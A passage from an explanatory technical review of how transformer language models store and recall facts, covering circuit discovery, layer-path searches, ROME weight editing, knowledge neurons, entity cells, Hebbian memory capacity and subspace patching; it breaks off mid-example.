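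Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the connections between components as well. They treated GPT-2 medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge is the contribution of one node to the input of a later one. They went through the edges in order, set each contribution to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer:

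$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o).$$

If the score was below a threshold, they permanently deleted the edge before moving to the next. The remaining edges formed the circuit.

In the circuit for "The official language of France is", a relation head in layer 14 outputs tokens such as "language". Another head in layer 14 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 receives both outputs, and after it "French" is the top token in the residual stream. Later heads only increase its probability. But the rank of "French" improves from the early layers onward, so the extraction is more gradual than Geva and colleagues describe.

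Yao and colleagues built one circuit per relation from facts the model got right, keeping fewer than 10% of the edges, and tested each circuit by running it without the rest of the model. On those facts, the right answer was among the circuit's top ten tokens 73% of the time on average. On held-out facts, the full model scored 0.44, the circuit 0.47 and a random circuit of the same size 0.00. For the countries of landmarks, the circuit scored 0.60 on the facts used to build it and 0.36 on held-out facts, compared with 0.16 for the full model. They suggest that other components add noise that hides knowledge the circuit has. Alternatively, the circuit may consist largely of relation heads, which would put well-known countries among its top ten tokens whatever the landmark, and some of these would be right. A top-ten score cannot distinguish this from recall, but swapping the subject could.

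These results come mostly from GPT-style models, and other model families may differ. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. Experiments on a new model should therefore test both attention and MLP layers.

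### Finding a small set of layers that is enough

The three-stage account places enrichment in the early layers but doesn't specify which of them a particular fact needs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for these layers one fact at a time. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German".

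The search has three parts. The first, called locking, finds the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. The experimenter copies the hidden states of the subject's tokens from one layer into every higher layer, so they stop changing, though later tokens can still attend to them. Processing of the subject is complete at the earliest layer where this leaves the answer "German" unchanged. That layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, but for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

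The second part, isolating, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. It needs a contrasting prompt with the same form and number of tokens but a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test layers 4 and 8, for example, the experimenter feeds Merkel's starting vectors directly into layer 4, bypassing the earlier layers, and feeds the output of layer 4 into layer 8. At all the other layers below 8, the experimenter replaces Merkel's hidden states with those of Gates, so that a head reading the subject there gets information that points to "English". After layer 8 the model runs normally. If it still outputs "German", layers 4 and 8 are enough.

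The third part is a greedy search for such a set. The experimenter tries the longest possible jump from the starting vectors, then shorter ones, until the model outputs the right answer. In the example, locking showed that the computation ends by layer 9. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. The longest jump that works from layer 4 is to layer 8. Each step must pass the isolation test both on its own and with the subject locked at layer 9. The search stops when it reaches layer 9, or earlier if locking the subject at the current layer already gives the answer.

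Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that removing any layer from it breaks the answer, though a shorter path may exist. In the example, layer 8 alone is not enough, because jumping past layer 4 failed. Layer 4 alone is not enough either, because otherwise the search would have stopped there. For longer paths, the same reasoning applies to each jump at the time the search makes it, but the search does not retest the finished path with each layer removed.

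To look for a second path, the researchers reran the search with longer jumps allowed and let it end at any layer up to the last, rather than by the layer that locking had found. The search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table compares these alternative paths with the primary ones. Path length counts the starting vectors as one step, and skip size appears to be the total number of layers skipped.

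| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average skip size | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Answer lost when Gates's states replace Merkel's after the path | 99.5% | 94.95% | 99.4% | 94.35% |
| Answer lost when Merkel's final state appears only after the path | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
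| Paths in which an earlier layer must pass information to later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

Nearly every fact needed several layers. The claim that paths are non-contiguous holds better for Qwen than for Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama. The other two thirds of Llama's primary paths were unbroken runs of early layers. The alternative paths skipped layers far more in both models.

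In the last rows of the table, replacing Merkel's states with Gates's after the end of the path almost always destroyed the answer, so the model relies on the final state. But when the researchers kept that state and used Gates's states in all the layers below, Llama lost the answer in 44.5% of cases. Some heads must therefore read the subject before its processing has finished. Even when every layer received the final state, Llama failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 62.65%, perhaps because the lower layers had never received such a state in training.

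In about 15% of paths, correct information about the subject had to leave the subject's tokens as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, because the model should not have computed "German" by then. The layer 0 heads may be passing on something about the name, which other tokens process further. If so, part of the recall happens outside the subject's tokens, and a search limited to those tokens will miss it.

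The gathering stage is also hard to confirm in individual cases. The researchers used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt and checks whether the model's output names what the state represents. They recovered the subject's full name at one or more points on only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Either the models retrieve many attributes without first forming a state that identifies the full name, or Patchscopes misses such states.

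Using Gates's states to fill the skipped layers could have shaped the paths, so the researchers repeated the search and filled those layers with the most recent state on the path instead. Average path lengths hardly changed. In Llama, they went from 5.91 to 5.88 for primary paths and from 9.47 to 8.99 for alternative ones. But the alternative paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The number of layers needed for a fact therefore seems fairly stable, but the location of a backup computation depends partly on how the skipped layers are filled.

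### Why several sets of layers can each be enough

Several different sets of layers can produce the same answer because each layer adds to the residual stream. If the experimenter skips a layer, the hidden state reaches the next one without that layer's addition. Suppose layers 3, 5 and 8 each add 1 to the subject's hidden state along a direction that represents "German", and the heads at the last token need a total of at least 2. Any two of these layers are then enough. Each pair is minimal, since removing either member leaves only 1, and no layer belongs to all three pairs. Testing the layers one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, because deleting one still leaves a total of 2 and restoring one alone gives only 1.

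Real layers are less interchangeable than this. A later layer may depend on what an earlier one has written, and Hochman and colleagues found paths that worked only as a whole. They also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact, and at least one such hybrid gave the right answer for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Alternative paths are longer, so one layer in a primary path may do work that several layers share in the alternative. Earlier evidence on interchangeability conflicts. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture about the middle layers on a finding that reordering layers changes a model's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite work in which arbitrary swaps did great damage.

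Any claim about where a fact is located should therefore specify the experiment. Often, more than one set of layers is enough to recover the fact when the other layers carry information about Bill Gates, but these alternative paths don't show which layers the model relies on when nobody intervenes. Hochman and colleagues say that the model may never use these paths in a normal run, and that the paths may be leftovers from training. They also tried only two limits on where a path could end and always took the longest jump, so they probably missed other paths. For unlearning, even an unused path could matter, because disabling the primary path does not show that the model can no longer compute the answer another way.

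### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their account of how the model stores facts by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters one MLP layer's second matrix $W$, which maps the layer's neuron activations to its output. They treat the activations at the subject's last token as a key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value the layer retrieves for that key. The key is the whole pattern of activations, so no single neuron has to represent the subject.

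Suppose an experimenter wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The first step is to find the tower's key, $k_*$. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the neuron activations at the last token.

The second step is to find the value, $v_*$. Without yet changing the weights, ROME uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when that vector replaces the layer's output at "Tower". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the tower as the same kind of thing.

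The third step writes the pair into the matrix. The new matrix $\hat W$ has to satisfy $\hat W k_* = v_*$ while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how strongly pairs of neurons are active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required.

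A layer with two neurons shows how the edit affects other subjects. Let $C$ be the identity matrix and $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$. For any key $k$, the edit adds $(k_* \cdot k)\,\Lambda$ to the output. A subject with the key $(0.8, -0.6)$ is unaffected because the dot product is 0. A subject with the key $(1, 0)$ gets 60% of the change and may also move towards Rome. In a real layer, $C^{-1}$ reduces such side effects by steering the edit away from activation patterns that are common in ordinary text. The added matrix has rank one, so it changes the layer's output only along the direction $\Lambda$. The edit is therefore closely related to a one-dimensional subspace patch.

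On 10,000 test statements, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which assumes nothing about how the layer stores facts, achieved 99.6%, so ROME's success on this test is weak evidence for its account of how facts are stored.

### Why tracing is a poor guide to where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with ROME by averaging causal tracing results across facts. For individual facts, however, Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where an edit will work. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in ROME's success, while the choice of layer explained nearly all of the variation.

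The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 of GPT-J may be weak evidence on its own, because ROME's average rewrite score there was 99%, which left little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tested other editing methods and tasks. The methods included MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and a constrained form of fine-tuning, applied to one layer or to five. Besides inserting a false answer, the tasks included erasing the right answer and making it more likely. Across all the combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, leaving much of it unexplained. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a tracing method that sets activations to zero instead of adding noise.

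The result for erasure is especially relevant to unlearning, since one would expect that knowing where a fact is would help in removing it. Tracing was slightly more useful in only one task, which required the edited model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. This task closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose a layer. All these results are for short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

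Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry information about the answer during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at another layer can then override what the storing layers contribute. One example from Yao and colleagues fits this suggestion. They examined a model in which ROME had changed the answer for one fact to "Intel". Before the edit, a head in layer 15 copied the token "controller" from the subject. After the edit, the same head extracted "Intel" from the subject's position, although its own weights had not changed. The edited model also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who had created Windows Server. The edit therefore seems to have added a strong signal that existing heads picked up, and it may not have replaced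 the old fact.

Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation based on their paths. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step that the answer depends on, whether or not that layer's weights hold the fact. They did not run editing experiments, so this remains a hypothesis. It also does not easily explain why edits at late layers succeed. ROME had an average rewrite score above 96% even at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but the primary paths in Llama and Qwen usually ended within the first quarter of the model. GPT-J may work differently, but an edit that late probably overrides a finished computation instead of altering one of its steps.

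One could test this directly by finding the paths for a set of facts, editing each fact at layers on and off its own path, and comparing the rewrite scores. If the explanation is right, whether a layer is on the path should predict edit success better than the choice of layer alone. The tracing effect hardly improved on that baseline.

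## Searching for the neurons that hold the fact

Once patching has narrowed a fact's location to a few layers, researchers can search the neurons in those layers. If a handful of neurons were enough to produce the answer, researchers could read the fact from those neurons' activations and remove it by changing the neurons' weights.

### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues made an early attempt to identify the neurons behind individual facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They worked with BERT, a model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. For several wordings of the same fact, they scored neurons by their influence on the right answer and called the top-scoring ones knowledge neurons.

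Their scores came from a method called integrated gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes slightly. A single gradient can mislead. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", and that raising it from 1 to 2 adds nothing more. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, although the neuron has contributed 3. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over all the values between a baseline activation $a'$ and the actual activation $a$:

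$$\mathrm{IG} = (a - a')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big(a' + \alpha(a-a')\Big)\, d\alpha,$$

where $m$ is the measure of success, such as the logit of "Paris". In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 3 for half of the way and 0 for the other half. The average is 1.5, and $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, which is the right contribution. In practice, experimenters average the gradient at a few points. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used ten, and they cite work that found the method noisy in deep models and expensive to compute accurately.

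A high score shows that the answer is sensitive to a neuron, but not that the neuron stores the fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small and took the 20 highest-scoring of its 3,072 neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored particular facts should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards function words such as "the" and "in", so zeroing the neurons lets through a fact that attention has already supplied.

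This evidence comes from one layer of a small model, where one would not expect to find the fact, since recall seems to happen mostly in earlier layers and at the subject's tokens. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. But the experiment shows that integrated gradients can return much the same neurons for unrelated facts. Niu and colleagues (2024) raised a related objection, that neurons chosen this way may serve grammar instead of knowledge. An experimenter can check for both problems by running the same search on other facts and on a purely grammatical task, then seeing which neurons turn up every time.

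### How one model looks up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, took on the more ambitious task of explaining how neurons compute a fact from the subject's name. They studied Pythia 2.8B using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model gave the correct sport a probability above 50% for every athlete. Names are a demanding test because the model usually has to combine their parts. For example, Michael Jordan plays basketball, but most people called Michael or Jordan do not.

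The Google DeepMind team first removed as much of the model as they could. One attention head in layer 16 extracted much of the information about the sport from the last token of the name. From this head's weights and the unembedding matrix, they built a linear probe for the three sports. Replacing all the computation from layer 16 onwards with the probe reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The same probe was already about 90% accurate at layer 6. Removing the attention heads from layer 2 onwards also lowered accuracy only slightly. With both simplifications, the lookup was reduced to MLP layers 2 to 6, which mapped names to sports with 85% accuracy. For two-token names, the input to these five layers was close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

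A sum of this kind explains why the lookup needs a non-linear function. If the five layers were linear, their outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would add up to the same total as their outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A model could not then recognise the two basketball players without also treating at least one of the mixed-up names as a basketball player. A single neuron can solve this for one name by computing

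$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1),$$

where each word stands for 1 if that token is present and 0 if it is absent. The result is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan".

The simplest hypothesis was that the five layers contain many such neurons working side by side. Each neuron would respond to many athletes, each athlete would activate many neurons, and the outputs of an athlete's neurons would add up to everything the model knows about that person. Google DeepMind's experiments contradicted this. If the neurons worked side by side, no MLP layer would depend on the one before it, but blocking the signals between layers reduced performance, especially for signals from layer 2. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about an athlete. To test this, the researchers collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and replaced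 one neuron's activation at a time with its average over all the athletes. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The neurons' effects were at least moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

The researchers also measured where the model combines the name's two parts. For each neuron, they took the activation for "Michael Jordan", subtracted the averages for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and added the average for names with neither part. The result is 1 for a neuron that requires both parts, 0 for a linear neuron, and −1 for a neuron that responds to either part. They compared this value before and after the neuron's non-linear function to separate what the neuron computed itself from what it received from earlier layers. The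 neurons that fed the layer 16 head directly had computed only about 23% of the total effect themselves (the median over athletes), so they were mostly passing on combinations that earlier neurons had made.

The researchers then considered whether the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, so that later layers can look it up. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe should not be able to predict the sport until the lookup begins. But a probe could predict it with 50% accuracy from the summed name vectors alone, compared with 33% for guessing, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from there. The layers do scramble names to some extent. On a scale from 0, where the relation between "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" stays perfectly linear, to 1, where it disappears, most of the MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for layers with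 randomised weights. The hypothesis therefore seems partly true, and the researchers found the partial version very hard to refute.

One neuron did have a clear role. Neuron 6045 of layer 5 is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, meaning the typical probability of the right answer fell from 85% to 75%. The model therefore usually gets the answer right without it. The neuron also responds to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". Even if it responded only to baseball, it would carry an answer that many athletes share, so no one could learn from it which athletes play baseball.

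Nanda and colleagues consider their attempt to explain the five layers mostly a failure, which they attribute to the task. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball. If a network follows a general rule, its intermediate activations may correspond to steps in that rule, but a network that has memorised the answers may compute nothing meaningful between the name and a rough first version of the answer. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and found those networks no easier to interpret.

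That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one kind of fact in one model, and the researchers could test only the mechanisms they thought of. They advise treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table and studying the directions in which those layers write the result. This goal is much less ambitious, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a fact is still there.

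### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues got better results from single neurons by looking for the subject instead of the fact. They call a neuron an entity cell if it responds strongly to one entity, such as a person or a city, whatever the prompt asks about it. To find one for Donald Trump, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a number $z$ by subtracting the neuron's average over 399 unrelated prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over them. The stability score of a neuron is

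$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the prompts about Trump. A neuron with $z$ values of 8 and 10 has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 18 has a higher mean, 10, but scores only $100/8 = 12.5$ because it depends too much on the wording. The score can also be high by accident. Values of 1.00 and 1.01 give about 202, although the neuron barely responds to the name. This is a real concern here, because the researchers report using only two prompts per entity.

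They ran the search on 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of them, the top-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5, roughly where the athlete study found the lookup in Pythia. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are titles but also ordinary words.

To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers multiplied their activations by a negative number. On a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is the level for an unknown name, multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test, meaning that suppressing them substantially damaged recall of their own entity without disrupting the model in general. But changing an activation from $a$ to $-3a$ is four times as large a change as setting it to zero. A neuron could pass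 because its reversed output interferes with recall, even if the model can recall the facts without it.

The injection test described earlier provides separate evidence. Activating the right neuron restored 63.3% of the known answers, while the controls restored almost none. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using up to five added just one more entity. However, the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, going up to 200 times the normal difference from the average activation. So a single neuron can be enough to trigger recall, but perhaps only at a strength that never occurs in ordinary use.

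The neuron seems to supply the subject's identity. The search found one neuron for "Barack Obama" and most misspellings of it, one for both "FBI" and its full name, and one for "Paris" written in several scripts. The identification is sometimes loose, since Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Later layers must still get from Obama's identity to his wife's name, and the experiments do not show where that information is stored. An unlearning method that suppressed the Obama neuron would therefore block many facts about him at once without removing any of them, and anyone able to reactivate the neuron could recover them.

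Entity cells also seem to depend on the model. The table shows how many of the 200 top-scoring neurons passed the suppression test in each model, and how many of those then passed the injection test.

| Model | Passed suppression | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

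Once a neuron had passed the suppression test, injection worked about as often in OLMo as in Qwen2.5. But suppressing a neuron in OLMo also impaired recall of the control entity, so OLMo's neurons are less selective. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. Evidence from the newer Qwen3-8B was weaker.

These results seem to conflict with the athlete study, in which different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. If one neuron had identified him, removing it should have affected all nine facts. Pythia may work differently from Qwen2.5, as Llama and Mistral seem to. The interventions also differed. Replacing an activation with its average is a much milder change than reversing and tripling it, and backup neurons may compensate for the milder one. Popularity could also matter. Yona and colleagues chose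 well-known people and places and found the clearest effects for popular entities, so their results may not extend to the obscure names that make up most of a model's knowledge.

### Tracing circuits neuron by neuron

An attribution graph is a diagram of the model's computation on one prompt, built without assuming in advance that one neuron matters most. The nodes are the units that contribute to the answer, and each connection is weighted by an estimate of how much one unit contributes through another. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) and Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs from the features of an auxiliary network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Arora and colleagues asked whether the model's own neurons would work as well.

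Their method scores all the neurons in one backward pass. They hold the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the gates inside the MLP neurons fixed at their values for a given prompt. The rest of the computation is almost linear, so a neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient estimates its contribution to the answer's logit. They score connections in a similar way. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and contributes 2 to the logit, and an earlier neuron supplies 1 of the 4. The connection between them then accounts for a quarter of that contribution, or 0.5.

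These scores are estimates, so Arora and colleagues checked the selected neurons in the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, so after "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is". They set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verbs remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the selected neurons to their averages, which should remove the difference if the selection isn't missing anything important. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, and a circuit of features from sparse autoencoders was no smaller.

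Researchers had favoured learned features partly because they compared them with a poor baseline, the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. That output belongs to the residual stream and has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. Neurons still did somewhat worse than learned features when scored with integrated gradients, but the new scoring method closed the gap.

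A small set of neurons can therefore be enough for a rule of grammar. The result also supports the worry about knowledge neurons, because a search for influential neurons succeeded on a task that involves no facts. A small set of neurons can still form a complex circuit. When the researchers also selected connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the effect.

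To study facts, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons scored above the threshold. Using automatically generated descriptions, the researchers picked out 23 of them by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name another state's capital, which is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

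They also found a neuron in layer 23 that had a strong effect on its own. Changing its activation made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of their 50 questions. Since it works for many states, this neuron carries something about the relation, much like the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, and is of little help in finding where the link from Texas to Austin is stored. The more specific groups contain neurons that are not very specific themselves. One of the three neurons for saying "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston. No neuron in the diagram seems to be reserved for this one fact. The model may get "Austin" from several neurons that each favour a range of answers and have only this one in common.

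### How a layer stores more facts than it has neurons

Sharing neurons in this way saves a lot of space. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much by constructing MLP layers that store a chosen list of facts. They treat each fact as a key, which is the vector the layer receives for the subject, and a value, which is the vector for the answer. The layer stores the fact if its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value. The margin is the difference between the dot product for the right value and the largest dot product for a wrong one.

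A layer with two neurons can store four facts. Suppose that the landmarks produce these activations:

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| Colosseum | 1 | −1 | Rome |
| Kinkakuji Temple | −1 | 1 | Kyoto |
| Space Needle | −1 | −1 | Seattle |

Negative activations are possible in recent models, which compute each activation as a product of two numbers. Let the four cities have value vectors $v_P$, $v_R$, $v_K$ and $v_S$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. To store the facts, give each neuron an output vector that adds up the four values, weighted by the neuron's activation for each subject:

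$$w_1 = v_P + v_R - v_K - v_S, \qquad w_2 = v_P - v_R + v_K - v_S.$$

For the Eiffel Tower, both activations are 1, so the layer's output is $w_1 + w_2 = 2v_P - 2v_S$. The score is 2 for Paris, 0 for Rome and Kyoto, and −2 for Seattle. The other three subjects work in the same way. Neuron 1 alone would raise the scores for Paris and Rome equally, and neuron 2 alone would raise those for Paris and Kyoto equally, so only the combination identifies Paris.

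This way of storing pairs is called a Hebbian memory. In general, the output for a subject contains its own value, plus some of the value of every other subject in proportion to how similar the two keys are. Garcia and colleagues call these extra contributions cross-talk. For $F$ facts in a layer with $m$ neurons and a residual stream of $d$ coordinates, they prove that the margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

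where $C$ is a constant, if the keys and values are spread evenly in all directions. The margin stays positive as long as $F \log F$ is small enough compared with $md$, which is proportional to the number of weights in the layer. So the number of facts is limited by the number of weights and not by the number of neurons. With a million facts and 4,096 coordinates, $d/\log F$ is about 300, so each neuron has room for roughly 300 facts, multiplied by a constant that this formula leaves open. Real keys and values are more clustered than the formula assumes, and clustering increases cross-talk and lowers the capacity.

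No other design could scale much better. If each of $F$ subjects can have any of $V$ answers, there are $V^F$ possible lists of facts, so recording which one is true takes at least $F \log_2 V$ bits. A layer with a fixed number of bits per weight therefore needs a number of weights at least proportional to $F \log V$. A layer with one neuron per fact needs far more, about $Fd$, because each of its $F$ neurons has about $d$ weights. The constructed layers needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as layers trained in the ordinary way to store the same number of facts.

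A model cannot fill a layer to this limit, because attention delivers an imprecise version of the key. In the example, if neuron 2's activation for the Eiffel Tower fell from 1 to −0.2, Rome would score 1.2 and Paris only 0.8. Garcia and colleagues confirmed that a layer placed inside a transformer became reliable only when its margin was well above zero. This may help explain why some well-known entities seem to have their own neuron. A dedicated neuron takes up more space but is less affected by cross-talk, so it could be worthwhile for a subject that comes up constantly. This explanation is a guess, since the theory treats all facts as equally important.

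The theory also provides little direct evidence about how trained language models store facts. Garcia and colleagues tested their layers in single-layer transformers, on artificial lists of facts. They prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of examples it has processed, after correcting for how its neurons vary together. But because this is true of any MLP layer and almost any large enough set of examples, it cannot show which facts a particular layer learned. The theory does show that sharing neurons is efficient, which is a good reason to expect training to produce it.

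In the two-neuron layer, setting neuron 1 to zero leaves Paris tied with Kyoto for the Eiffel Tower and creates a similar tie for each of the other landmarks. Removing only the Eiffel Tower's location requires subtracting $v_P$ from both neurons' output vectors. The layer then no longer favors Paris over Rome or Kyoto for the Eiffel Tower, but it still gives the right answers for the other three landmarks. This edit acts only along the direction $(1, 1)$ in activation space. A search that scores neurons one at a time would miss this direction, because both neurons matter equally for all four facts.

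## Learning a subspace that carries the fact

To test whether a direction such as $(1, 1)$ carries the Eiffel Tower's location, an experimenter has to change a layer's activations along that direction only. A subspace patch does this. Finding the right directions in a space with thousands of dimensions is harder.

### The subspace patch

Let $a_{\text{base}}$ and $a_{\text{source}}$ be the activations of the same component on the base and source prompts, and let $v$ be a direction. The patched activation is

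$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\, v .$$

The bracket is the difference between the two projections, so the patch moves the base activation along $v$ until its projection equals that of the source. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a source activation of $(2, 1)$ and a base activation of $(0, 1)$. The projections are 2 and 0.8, which differ by 1.2. The patch adds $1.2v = (0.72, 0.96)$ to the base, which gives $(0.72, 1.96)$. It doesn't change the part of the base activation at right angles to $v$, which is $(-0.48, 0.36)$.

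For $k$ directions, Huang and colleagues write the directions as the rows of a matrix $W$. Multiplying an activation by $W^{\top}W$ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, so the patch is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = (I - W^{\top}W)\, a_{\text{base}} + W^{\top}W\, a_{\text{source}},$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. With one direction, this is the same as the first formula. With as many directions as there are coordinates, it replaces the whole activation.

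The rows of $W$ must be perpendicular, or the patch counts some of the change twice. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ together span the whole plane, so patching both should turn the base $(0, 1)$ into the source $(2, 1)$. But adding the two separate changes, $(2, 0)$ and $(0.72, 0.96)$, to the base gives $(2.72, 1.96)$. Any set of perpendicular directions that spans the same subspace gives the same patch, so we have no reason to expect any single row of $W$ to have a meaning of its own.

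A single pair of prompts cannot determine the right direction. In the example, the source minus the base is $(2, 0)$, so patching along $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 1)$, which is the entire source activation. The same thing happens in any number of dimensions, because the difference between two activations always lies along one direction. Patching along that direction would turn "Paris" into "Rome" whenever replacing the whole activation does, but it would also copy every other difference between the two landmarks. Similarly, $k$ directions are enough to copy the whole source activation for $k$ pairs, so an experimenter needs many more pairs than directions.

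### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace by gradient descent. Earlier work had tried groups of neurons one by one. DAS starts from a hypothesis expressed as a causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.

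Their simplest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The causal model has one variable for each input. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, the activations of the network's two hidden units are

$$x_1\,(0.94, 0.34) + x_2\,(-0.34, 0.94),$$

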